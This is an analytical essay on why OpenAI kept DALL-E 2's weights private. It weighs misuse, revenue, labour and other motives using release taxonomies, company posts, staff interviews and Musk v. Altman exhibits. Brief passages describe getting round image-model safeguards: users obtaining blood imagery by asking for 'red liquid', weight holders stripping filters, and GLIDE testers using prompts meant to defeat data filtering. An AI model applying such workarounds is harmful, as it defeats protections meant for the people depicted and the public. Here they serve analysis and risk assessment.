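# Why OpenAI did not release the DALL-E 2 model weights

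## What OpenAI withheld and how a motive can be inferred

DALL-E 2 is an AI system that makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI announced it on April 6, 2022, and let a small group of people use it on OpenAI's own servers. The company did not publish the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it without the developer's involvement.

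OpenAI warned at the time that people could misuse the system and that it could cost creative workers their jobs. Critics replied that the company was protecting a product. Both claims can be true. The dispute also confuses OpenAI's stated reasons with its actual motives and with whether the decision was justified. A company can be honest about its reasons and still decide badly, and a decision made for money may still prevent harm.

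### The system and its weights

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2 as a chain of neural networks. It uses CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists. When a user types a caption, a network called the prior predicts the list that a matching picture would have. A second network, the decoder, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by that list, to produce a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side.

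In the version that Ramesh and colleagues tested, the prior has about 1 billion weights, the decoder 3.5 billion, and the two networks that enlarge the image 700 million and 300 million. The total is about 5.5 billion, excluding CLIP. Stored at two bytes each, as is common, the weights would take up about 11 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Producing them was much harder, since OpenAI trained the image-making networks on roughly 250 million captioned images.

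Someone with those files could run the system privately, with no account and no record of their requests. They could also leave out most of the safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) lists the ones OpenAI reported: it filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked certain prompts, checked finished images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Only the data filtering affects the weights. The other safeguards run on OpenAI's servers and would not be included in a download. Even the effect of the filtering is not permanent, since a holder of the weights can train the model further on the kinds of pictures that OpenAI removed.

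Someone with a model's weights could also use them to start a business. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) makes this point about Stable Diffusion, a comparable image model whose weights Stability AI published in August 2022. Anyone with basic programming skill and recent graphics cards could use those weights to open a competitor to OpenAI's service without paying Stability AI a licence fee.

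The motive is hard to infer because withholding the weights gives a developer control over both misuse and sales. A developer that cares about only one of these still has reason to withhold them, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which one it cares about.

### What OpenAI published in April 2022

OpenAI published a good deal about DALL-E 2. The paper by Ramesh and colleagues describes the design, the size of each network and the training settings in enough detail to help a well-funded rival build something similar. OpenAI also released sample images and a system card, a document on the system's risks, tests and safeguards, titled "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". During the preview, from April to July 2022, selected users could try the system for non-commercial purposes.

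OpenAI withheld the model's weights and training data. It later said it had trained the model on "hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet", but according to *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, it declined to give the exact sources.

In an appendix to the paper, Ramesh and colleagues describe a "production version" of DALL-E 2, separate from the models in the experiments, which OpenAI had trained on a larger dataset filtered for quality and safety. They explain that this version includes changes for "product and safety requirements", such as inpainting, which lets a user edit part of a picture, and preventing the model from memorising training images. So the people who built DALL-E 2 had both a product and its safety in mind by April 2022. On launch day, however, Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop* that OpenAI described the system as a research project and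 not a commercial product. The two descriptions are compatible if "product" meant a future one, but neither explains why the weights stayed private.

OpenAI had also withheld the image generator of the first DALL-E, which it introduced in January 2021. It released one component of that system, but the network that generates images from text "is not part of this code release", according to OpenAI's *DALL-E* code page. Kahn describes the first DALL-E's pictures as mostly cartoonish, so the risk of convincing fake photographs cannot be the whole reason OpenAI kept its image generators, although it may have strengthened the habit.

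### Where DALL-E 2 falls on the scale of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from publishing nothing to publishing everything. Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which funded it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image model Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time, with research between the steps | OpenAI's language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
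| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | DALL-E 2, Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through a programming interface (API), sometimes with extra functions | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | The language models GPT-J and BLOOM |

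Solaiman classifies DALL-E 2 as hosted access and notes that it moved to an API seven months later. The move from website to API matters little for the question of weights because the model stays on the developer's machines either way, so "hosted access" can refer to both. "Open-weight release" means that anyone may download the weights. It covers the fully open level but only part of the downloadable level because, as Solaiman notes, a developer can also limit downloads to selected people.

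On this scale, more openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman observes that a host can revoke a user's access, whereas downloadable models make it easier for users to disable content filters. A host can also count the images users make and the suspected violations among them, which no developer can do for copies of a model that run on other people's computers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported in May 2022 that early users had made over 3 million images. The company's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags.

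DALL-E 2 also partly fits the second level, because OpenAI expanded access in steps. GPT-2's staged release ended with the full model being made public, while the stages for DALL-E 2 gave more people access to a hosted service. The phrase "staged release" fits both, but it can wrongly imply that OpenAI was going to release DALL-E 2's weights.

### Four decisions

Arguments about DALL-E 2 being "closed" tend to treat four decisions as one:

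- OpenAI kept the weights.
- It limited the number of users, beginning with what OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives as 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people.
- It barred commercial use during the preview.
- It later charged for images.

A developer can make any of these choices without the others. It could withhold the weights but let everyone use the model for free on a website, publish the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use, or charge the first 200 users from the first day. OpenAI reversed two of the four choices within six months. In July 2022 it gave users the right to sell their images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* states that this included images made during the preview. In September it dropped the waiting list but still did not release the weights.

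A reason for one decision may therefore have no bearing on another. Jang said the pace of new admissions depended on what OpenAI was learning and on its confidence in the safety system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page gives the same account under the heading of phased deployment. That is a reason to admit users gradually, but it no longer applies once the service is open to everyone. Neither page mentions the weights.

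OpenAI also began charging in July. Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) reported 50 free credits to start, 15 more each month, and a package of 115 credits for $15. Each credit bought three or four images, so a paying user spent about three to four cents per image. The price alone does not show whether OpenAI wanted to make a profit or cover its costs. Generating images did cost OpenAI money, since with the settings in the paper, a single image takes more than 350 passes through the networks, 250 of them through the largest.

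### What kind of company OpenAI was

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and could not raise the money as a nonprofit. It capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

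In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that month that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner. According to Kahn, OpenAI's only commercial product by April 2022 was paid access to GPT-3 through an API.

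This structure gives some support to both sides. The board could put safety ahead of income, but a cap of 100 times the investment still allowed large profits, and a nonprofit that needs billions for its mission has its own reasons to want revenue. OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in October 2025, when Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That stake is poor evidence about a decision made three years earlier.

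### Stated reasons, operative reasons and evidence

A stated reason is one that the developer gave publicly for a release decision. An operative reason is one that motivated the people who made the decision, whether or not they stated it. A decision is overdetermined when any one of several reasons would have been enough for it.

Suppose a woman refuses to lend her neighbour her car on Saturday and tells him that her insurance does not cover other drivers. This is true, and she would never lend the car without cover. She also needs the car on Saturday, but does not mention it. The neighbour buys his own cover and asks again, and she still says no. He now knows that something besides insurance was enough to make her refuse. He would be wrong to conclude that she had lied or that insurance had played no part. He would have learned more if she had said yes, because he would then know that she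 had no other reason strong enough to refuse.

Inferring a company's motive works in much the same way. One looks for a moment when a single reason falls away or a new temptation appears, and watches whether the conduct changes. How much an observation then counts depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than another. In the notation of probability, for explanations A and B and evidence E:

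odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose a company worried only about misuse and a company interested only in revenue would each keep the weights with a probability of 95%. The fraction then equals one, and learning that OpenAI kept them favours neither motive. Now suppose a rival publishes a similar model, after which the revenue-minded company would still keep its weights with a probability of 90% and the misuse-minded one with a probability of 60%. If OpenAI then keeps its weights, the odds shift modestly towards revenue, by a factor of 1.5. These numbers are invented for illustration. The formula compares only two explanations at a time, so a result that favours "only revenue" over "only misuse" does not rule out "both".

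### What each explanation predicts

Besides misuse, labour and revenue, at least three other motives are plausible: running cost, reputation and copyright. Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces fantastical images of most anything you can imagine* reported that OpenAI had limited the first DALL-E partly to avoid a "Tay-esque situation", and had protected its successor in a similar way. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. *The DALL-E Dilemma* (2022) describes legal scholars' worry that commercial use of DALL-E 2 could lead to mass copyright infringement. American courts consider whether a use is commercial when they decide if it is "fair use", the defence that OpenAI has invoked for AI training.

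The table lists what a developer acting on each motive alone would most likely do, except in the mixture row, which combines the misuse and revenue motives. The entries are deductions from the motives, not findings. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that two or more explanations share and that therefore cannot distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Weights | User limits | Price | Commercial use | Once a rival publishes similar weights |
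|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Keep † | Start small, widen as safeguards improve † | No clear prediction | Ban during tests, then allow † | Less reason to keep them † |
| Labour | Keep † | Stay small while jobs are at risk | Charge enough not to undercut artists, or pay them | Ban while jobs are at risk | Less reason to keep them † |
| Revenue and competition | Keep † | Widen once the service can handle demand † | Charge † | Allow once customers pay | Keep, and compete on quality and price † |
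| Mixture | Keep † | Start small, widen as safeguards improve † | Charge † | Ban during tests, then allow † | Keep, and compete on quality and price † |
| Running cost | Publish, or no preference | Widen once the service can handle demand † | Charge † | No clear prediction | No change |
| Reputation | Keep † | Start small, widen as safeguards improve † | No clear prediction | Ban during tests, then allow † | Keep, since any scandal would bear OpenAI's name |
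| Copyright | Keep † | No clear prediction | Avoid charging | Ban until the law is clear | Keep until the law is clear |

OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights is the least informative evidence of its motive, because every explanation except running cost predicts it. A company that could not afford to generate images for everyone would gain by letting people generate them on their own machines, so running cost may explain the waiting list and the price but not the refusal to publish the weights.

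OpenAI's policy on commercial use is more helpful for telling the explanations apart. A developer worried mainly about artists' livelihoods would keep a ban on commercial use, because images for book covers and advertisements are the ones that replace paid work. OpenAI lifted its ban in the month it began charging. This makes it less likely that concern for artists' work or fear of copyright suits was the main influence on that decision. It is much weaker evidence about why OpenAI withheld the weights, since a company might accept that a service it can adjust will take some work from artists, and still refuse a release it can never take back.

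The last column comes closest to the neighbour's second request. Misuse and labour arguments weaken when a similar model is already free to download, because the marginal risk (the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible) is smaller. Commercial reasons do not weaken in the same way. Still, a developer that cared only about misuse might withhold its weights if it thought its model was more capable than the rival's, or if it wanted to avoid setting an example for later, more dangerous systems. OpenAI had considered its influence on others, warning in its system card that merely demonstrating the technology could lead them to invest more in it. A Vox article quotes the passage, and the AI Incident Database reposts it.

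The hardest explanation to refute is that OpenAI was concerned about both misuse and revenue. This explanation predicts the same cautious start as misuse alone and the same response to a rival's release as revenue alone, so almost any conduct that fits one of the two will also fit the mixture. OpenAI's conduct can show that neither concern alone would have produced the whole pattern, but working out how much each one mattered requires evidence of what people at OpenAI told each other when they decided.

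## Public statements of the reasons for restricted access

In its 2022 posts about DALL-E 2, OpenAI explained why it limited the number of users, filtered the training images and later admitted more people, but it gave no reason for withholding the weights. It had explained why it withheld the weights of three earlier models: GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and the image generator GLIDE in 2021. Those explanations are the closest thing to a stated reason for DALL-E 2, though they differ from model to model.

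### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company said "we are not releasing the trained model" because of concerns about malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) listed fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as the uses OpenAI feared.

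Many researchers did not believe OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. Some claimed that OpenAI was withholding the model only to attract media attention.

OpenAI's next steps support its stated reason. The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights. OpenAI published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model of 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile it watched public forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no large-scale misuse, and the people talking about it showed little technical skill. A student in Munich had also replicated the model but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown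 University had published a similar one. OpenAI concluded that keeping the model secret would no longer stop a determined person.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 after first withholding it, which suggests that by then it had no strong enough reason to keep the model private apart from those it had stated. This is only weak evidence about its reasons in 2022, because OpenAI did not yet sell access to any model in 2019.

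A company's account of its reasons can also become more orderly over time, as happened with GPT-2. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI "chose a staged release process" and counted the small February model as the first stage. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI first decided to withhold the model and moved to staged release only in May. The two accounts are consistent on what OpenAI published and when, but the November report presents a change of mind as a plan. OpenAI also made several of its statements about DALL-E 2 after the decisions they describe.

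### The three reasons of 2020

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API. In a list of questions and answers on the announcement page, OpenAI (2020) asked itself why it had not open-sourced the models and gave three reasons:

1. Selling access helped to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. Many of the models were very large and expensive to run, so only larger companies could have made use of the weights. An API would bring the technology to smaller ones.
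3. An API made it easier to respond to misuse. Since OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API" and widen access over time.

OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for keeping weights private, but it did not say the reasons were in order of importance, so revenue may not have mattered most. OpenAI was also citing misuse as a reason at the time.

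The misuse argument had also changed since GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the model, looked for signs of abuse, and published the weights when it found few. Under the 2020 API approach, it would approve each customer's application before launch, cut off those who used the model for harassment, deception or spam, and refine its rules as it learned. If OpenAI finds little abuse under this approach, it accepts more customers and can keep the weights private indefinitely without going back on what it said.

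### GLIDE, the model before DALL-E 2

The most relevant statement about weights came in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) presented an image generator with a main network of 3.5 billion weights and a second network of 1.5 billion to enlarge the pictures. They wrote that releasing it without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes. OpenAI therefore published only a version with 300 million weights, trained on filtered images.

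The filter removed pictures of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. The researchers tested what could happen "if the model weights were open sourced". They tried prompts designed to defeat the filter and never got a recognisable human. They also combined the small model with a public version of CLIP, as an outsider could. This combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, but the quality was roughly the same as when they used the same CLIP model with an image generator that was already public. The comparison assessed how much risk the release would add to what was already possible, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

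Removing people from the training data made the public model less useful to everyone, and it makes sense mainly as a precaution against misuse or the scandal that misuse could bring. A revenue-minded company could also have published a small model and kept the large one, but the smaller size alone would have been enough to protect sales. The scores that Nichol and colleagues reported imply that people would find the large network's picture more realistic than one from an unfiltered network of 300 million weights about 65% of the time.

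Four of GLIDE's eight authors went on to write the DALL-E 2 paper with one other colleague, and a fifth, Pamela Mishkin, was the first author of DALL-E 2's system card. In the paper, Ramesh and colleagues wrote that DALL-E 2's improvements "raise the risk profile over GLIDE". They explained that as the technology matures, its images show fewer signs of being AI-generated and are easier to mistake for authentic ones. However, their own tests found no gain in realism over GLIDE, with people picking DALL-E 2's image as the more photorealistic 48.9% of the time. DALL-E 2's clear advantage was the variety of its images.

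If these researchers thought the full GLIDE model too risky to publish in December, the same argument applied to DALL-E 2 in April, but they did not make that argument. They wrote that the risks depend on the safeguards in place and on who has access, and they referred readers to the system card.

### The system card and the April announcement

OpenAI began the card by warning that, without enough guardrails, models like DALL-E 2 could produce "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content" (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). It went on to discuss the risks of explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation, economic effects (including lost jobs) and copyright. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), which summarises several of these risks, singles out editing as a problem. Users can erase or add objects in a real photograph to make a false picture of a real event, which makes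 it harder for researchers to decide how to share such a model responsibly.

Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* quotes the card's explanation of restricted access. OpenAI capped the preview at 400 people so that staff could review the images and study misuse. About 200 were OpenAI employees, and another 165 were "company friends", including board members, a few Microsoft employees, and employees' friends and relatives. Ten were creative professionals and the rest were researchers. OpenAI admitted that this approach was not inclusive and could favour certain groups, but thought it was the right starting point.

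Most of the quoted passage concerns the number of users, but one sentence bears more directly on the weights. OpenAI wrote that its limits followed the model of "structured capability access" that had guided the deployment of GPT-3. Structured access is a form of hosted access, so the sentence implies a safety reason for withholding the weights. However, OpenAI's fullest explanation of its decision to offer GPT-3 this way lists revenue alongside misuse.

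In the same passage, OpenAI cited a deployment strategy that it had "recently outlined". This matches its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published on March 3, five weeks before DALL-E 2. In it, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Such unexpected misuse is a serious argument for hosted access, because a developer that cannot predict misuse needs a way to respond after release.

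The post also makes safety and commerce harder to separate. OpenAI said it had trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of its alignment research, not to increase sales, and that customers strongly preferred them. It also said it would invest in safety even when doing so reduced commercial usefulness, but gave no example of withholding weights.

OpenAI's announcement page gave a simpler reason for the preview, quoted in ETCentric's *DALL-E 2 by OpenAI Creates Images Based on Descriptions*. Trusted users would "help us learn about the technology's capabilities and limitations". The page also called DALL-E 2 a research project that was not available in the API. But The Decoder reported in April that OpenAI planned a market launch for the summer, and Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI intended to offer the tool to graphic designers and other creative workers.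 The "research project" label therefore explains only the temporary ban on commercial use.

### Posts from May to September 2022

OpenAI's later posts explain why it was letting more people in.

| Month | Statement | Decision it explains | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Jang | Admitting up to 1,000 people a week | Early use had improved the filters and the detection of violations |
| June | OpenAI on training data | Removing some training images | Needed in order to share DALL-E 2 with "a broad audience" |
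| July | OpenAI on bias | Inviting more users | More diverse pictures of people, better filters and monitoring |
| July | OpenAI on the beta | Inviting 1 million people, charging, allowing commercial use | Safety improvements for the wider access, users' own plans for the commercial use, and nothing for the charge |
| September | OpenAI on the waiting list | Opening to everyone | Stronger filters and new ways to stop misuse |

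The section "Phased deployment based on learning" on OpenAI's product page also dates from this later period, since it mentions the July beta, and it describes the first months of access in retrospect.

Of these statements, the post on training data is the most relevant to the weights, because filtering is the one safeguard that would stay with a downloaded model. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and set them to remove anything doubtful, which eliminated about 5% of the dataset. It accepted that loss because a developer can easily train a model on new material later but can hardly remove what it has already learned. As a side effect, the filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, against 6% for "man", and OpenAI had to give some of the remaining images more weight to correct the balance. It also deleted near-duplicates, almost a quarter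 of the images, to stop the model from reproducing training images. OpenAI noted that such copying could raise questions of copyright and privacy.

OpenAI adapted the data-filtering method it had used for GLIDE to prepare DALL-E 2 to run on its own servers. It had removed images of people from GLIDE's training data and then checked whether the weights were safe to publish. It left such images in the data for DALL-E 2 and used prompt filters and monitoring to control what users did with the model. Keeping the model on its own servers is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive, since pictures of people are among the most open to abuse and also among the most useful to customers.

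The posts also omit some reasons for limiting use. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2022) reported that preview users could make only 50 images a day, to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, it credited its improved safety systems. VentureBeat noted that Midjourney had opened to the public in July and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. Competition may have influenced the timing, though the safety improvements may also have been real and necessary.

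Press reports sometimes stretched what OpenAI had said. Futurism, citing NPR, wrote in July 2022 that OpenAI had withheld its product from the public for fear of misinformation and hateful images. That is a fair account of the waiting list, but readers could easily mistake it for OpenAI's reason for keeping the weights. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* quotes OpenAI telling users that "safe usage of the platform is our highest priority", which could easily be misread in the same way. The platform was the hosted service, and OpenAI was explaining the warnings it showed to people who broke its rules.

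### The 2024 comment to the NTIA

OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for views on models whose weights are widely available. OpenAI (2024) said it had "several motivations" for offering GPT-3 through an API and quoted two from its 2020 announcement, revenue and misuse. It left out the size and cost of the models without explaining why.

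The comment lists CLIP and the speech-recognition model Whisper as models whose weights OpenAI had published, and says the company had kept its "flagship" models behind APIs and products. It does not mention DALL-E. CLIP and Whisper do not generate images, so a developer worried about fake pictures could publish both with little concern. They were also not flagship products, so the pattern fits a commercial motive just as well.

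OpenAI supported its case for hosted access by describing its work with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them. The example is strong, but it comes from after 2022, so it cannot have influenced the decision about DALL-E 2.

OpenAI also conceded that removing a model's safeguards, which it said a holder of the weights can often do, had "limited consequences" for the time being because even its most capable models were not especially risky. It was discussing catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The concession therefore does not undercut the misuse argument for keeping a two-year-old image generator private, since a model that is harmless in that sense can still be good at producing fake photographs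 of real people.

### How well the 2020 reasons fit DALL-E 2

OpenAI's earlier argument that only large companies would benefit from the weights, because of the cost of running the model, fits DALL-E 2 badly. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs several data-centre chips to run. Its weights take up about 350 gigabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for DALL-E 2. GLIDE was nearly the same size as DALL-E 2, and Nichol and colleagues reported that it took 15 seconds to make an image on a single Nvidia A100, before any work to speed it up. A small business could rent one of these data-centre chips.

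By September 2022, according to OpenAI, users were making more than 2 million images a day. Generating that many at GLIDE's speed would occupy about 350 A100 GPUs around the clock. The cost of serving all users could explain the price and the waiting list, but not the decision not to release the weights.

The misuse argument fits better, mainly because OpenAI had applied it to GLIDE, an image model of similar size and realism, only four months earlier and had explicitly connected it to the weights. The preview's safeguards also depended on OpenAI hosting the model, since Jang reported that the company was still adjusting its text filters and detection of violations in May.

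The need for revenue, a reason OpenAI gave in 2020 but did not repeat in 2022, could also explain why it withheld the DALL-E 2 weights. The argument was not specific to language models, and OpenAI still needed money for research, planned to bring DALL-E 2 to market, and began charging for it in July 2022. But OpenAI had also published the weights of CLIP, so a general need for money did not decide every release. The argument applies to DALL-E 2 only if OpenAI saw the model as a product to sell, and the reported plan for a summer launch makes that likely.

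### What a statement can prove about motive

A company's public statement of a reason is weaker evidence that the reason affected its decision if the company would probably have given it anyway. Concern about misuse makes a developer look responsible, so a company might mention it even if it had little effect on the decision. Admitting that a nonprofit's subsidiary keeps its models private partly for money is less flattering, so a company has less reason to make that up.

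Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company acting on concern about misuse would mention it 95% of the time, and a company not acting on it would mention it 70% of the time. Mentioning it then raises the odds that it was a real motive by a factor of about 1.4. If a company acting on revenue would admit it 40% of the time, and any other company would do so 5% of the time, the admission raises the odds by a factor of 8. On these assumptions, OpenAI's 2020 remark about income is stronger evidence of its motives than several warnings about harm.

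Silence about revenue is weaker evidence than a mention of it. With the same numbers, a company acting on revenue would not mention it 60% of the time and any other company would not mention it 95% of the time, so silence lowers the odds of a revenue motive by only about a third. The 2022 posts should lower the odds by less than that, because OpenAI was explaining who could use DALL-E 2 rather than why it withheld the weights, and had little reason to mention revenue whatever its motives were.

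A public statement is also more useful when it commits a company to something outsiders can check. OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and it released the model after finding little. In 2022 it said it would give more people access to DALL-E 2 as its safety systems improved, and it did. But it did not say under what conditions it would release the DALL-E 2 weights, so it could withhold them indefinitely without contradicting itself.

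The statements also came from people with different roles at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote the 2020 announcement with two others. The first author of the 2022 system card was Mishkin, a researcher who had worked on GLIDE, and her co-authors included Miles Brundage, whom Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) identifies as OpenAI's head of policy research. The system card's authors were responsible for assessing the risks, and they could describe them sincerely even if the executives who approved the release were also thinking about sales.

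## Testimony from staff and testers, and court exhibits

In 2022, OpenAI staff and outside testers spoke more frankly about DALL-E 2 in interviews than the company did in its posts, but they said very little about the model's weights. Four years later, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made public some OpenAI executives' private messages about openness and competition. None of the messages described in press coverage of the case mentions DALL-E.

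### The testers' advice

In February 2022, two months before it announced DALL-E 2, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to act as its red team and look for flaws and harmful uses. One of their main suggestions, Vox reported, was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so.

The advice is good evidence that safety influenced the launch, because it came beforehand and from people outside the company. It is also relevant to the weights, since OpenAI could not have limited DALL-E 2 to trusted users while letting anyone download it. But the testers were advising on the initial release, so their suggestion cannot explain why OpenAI still withheld the weights after September 2022, when anyone could sign up.

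OpenAI would probably have kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers whatever the testers recommended. It had offered GPT-3 through an API since 2020 and had held back the first DALL-E's image generator in 2021. The testers' advice more likely affected how many people got access and what they could do with their images.

In 2021 Vox asked Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, whether it made sense for businesses to use GPT-3 while scholars were still examining it for bias. She answered that OpenAI had so far let both happen at once and that "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI then barred commercial use of DALL-E 2 for the first three and a half months after its launch. Agarwal made her remark the year before the launch, so OpenAI cannot have invented the idea afterwards to justify the ban.

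Some testers told WIRED in 2022 that they had doubts about the release, but OpenAI went ahead with the preview. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, defended the preview to Vox, arguing that researchers learn things from limited use that they could not have foreseen. Vox's reporter was not convinced, since OpenAI already knew about many of the problems, such as pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that followed racial and gender stereotypes. This dispute was about whether to let anyone use the system yet, but people who thought a preview for 400 users was premature would presumably have objected even more to publishing the weights.

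### What staff said about rivals and unknown risks

Brundage also told Vox that some researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw "that others were catching up", a motive that does not appear in OpenAI's posts. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Vice's *The AI that draws what you type is very racist* spoke only about safeguards, saying the team had curated the training data, built filters, and set up human and automated monitoring.

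Brundage's remark is credible because it was unflattering to OpenAI, whose own system card had warned about spurring others on. The remark explains why OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 early, but it does not explain why the company kept the weights, since a paper and some sample images were enough to establish that OpenAI was first.

Rivalry could also have been a reason to withhold the weights, since competitors could have used them to build on DALL-E 2 directly instead of reproducing it. Brundage was describing the mood among some researchers, who may have had little say in the decision, and he did not say that rivalry was a reason for it.

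Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, gave a reason that better explains why OpenAI withheld the weights. In July 2022 she told NPR that there were "a lot of unknown unknowns" OpenAI wanted to understand, according to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022). At the time, OpenAI banned images of ballot boxes, protests and real people, and it expected to add more rules as it learned. Users had already found ways around the existing rules. For example, DALL-E 2 refused requests for blood but would draw "red liquid". Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could close such a loophole for every user at once.

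Jang was explaining how fast OpenAI admitted users, though, and she spoke in the month it began charging them. Neither she nor Brundage said in these interviews why OpenAI did not release the weights.

### The lawsuit and its exhibits

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had paid for. He owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

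In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's leaders had to hand over private messages and give depositions (sworn answers to lawyers' questions before a trial). The court unsealed thousands of pages in January 2026, and Heath (2026) published extracts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. As the trial exhibits became public, Field (2026) described them for The Verge in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

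Neither The Verge's descriptions nor Heath's extracts mention DALL-E. The Verge's list stops on May 1, 2026, more than two weeks before the verdict, so a later exhibit may mention it. Even if none does, the omission is weak evidence about motive, because the lawyers chose documents for a dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit status. Musk's side wanted signs of greed, and OpenAI's side wanted signs that Musk had agreed to its plans.

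These are the messages most relevant to openness:

| Date | Writer and recipient | Subject | Time from DALL-E 2's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2015 | Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, to Musk | Control over dangerous releases | More than six years before |
| January 2016 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to Musk and Altman | Whether to share research | Six years before |
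| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, to Musk | Competing with Google | Four years before |
| October 2020 | Altman to Musk | GPT-3 and Microsoft | 18 months before |
| 2022, exact date unknown | Sutskever and Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, to each other and colleagues | Open-source releases and Stability AI | Unknown |
| October 1, 2022 | Altman to OpenAI's board | An open language model | Almost six months after |

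### Early messages about openness

OpenAI's founders planned to restrict some releases before they had anything to sell. In an October 2015 email, Altman suggested a "Safety Board" as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These emails make it harder to argue that OpenAI invented its safety concerns as a cover for its later business. However, they concern much greater dangers than fake photographs, so they do not show that the same worry applied to DALL-E 2.

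A better-known email, from Sutskever in January 2016, followed a message to Musk from Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI lab DeepMind. Hassabis had written that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all and could be very dangerous, and had linked to a blog essay on the subject. Sutskever summarised the essay for his colleagues. It argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough computing power to build the unsafe one. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company approached its goal. He wrote that the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

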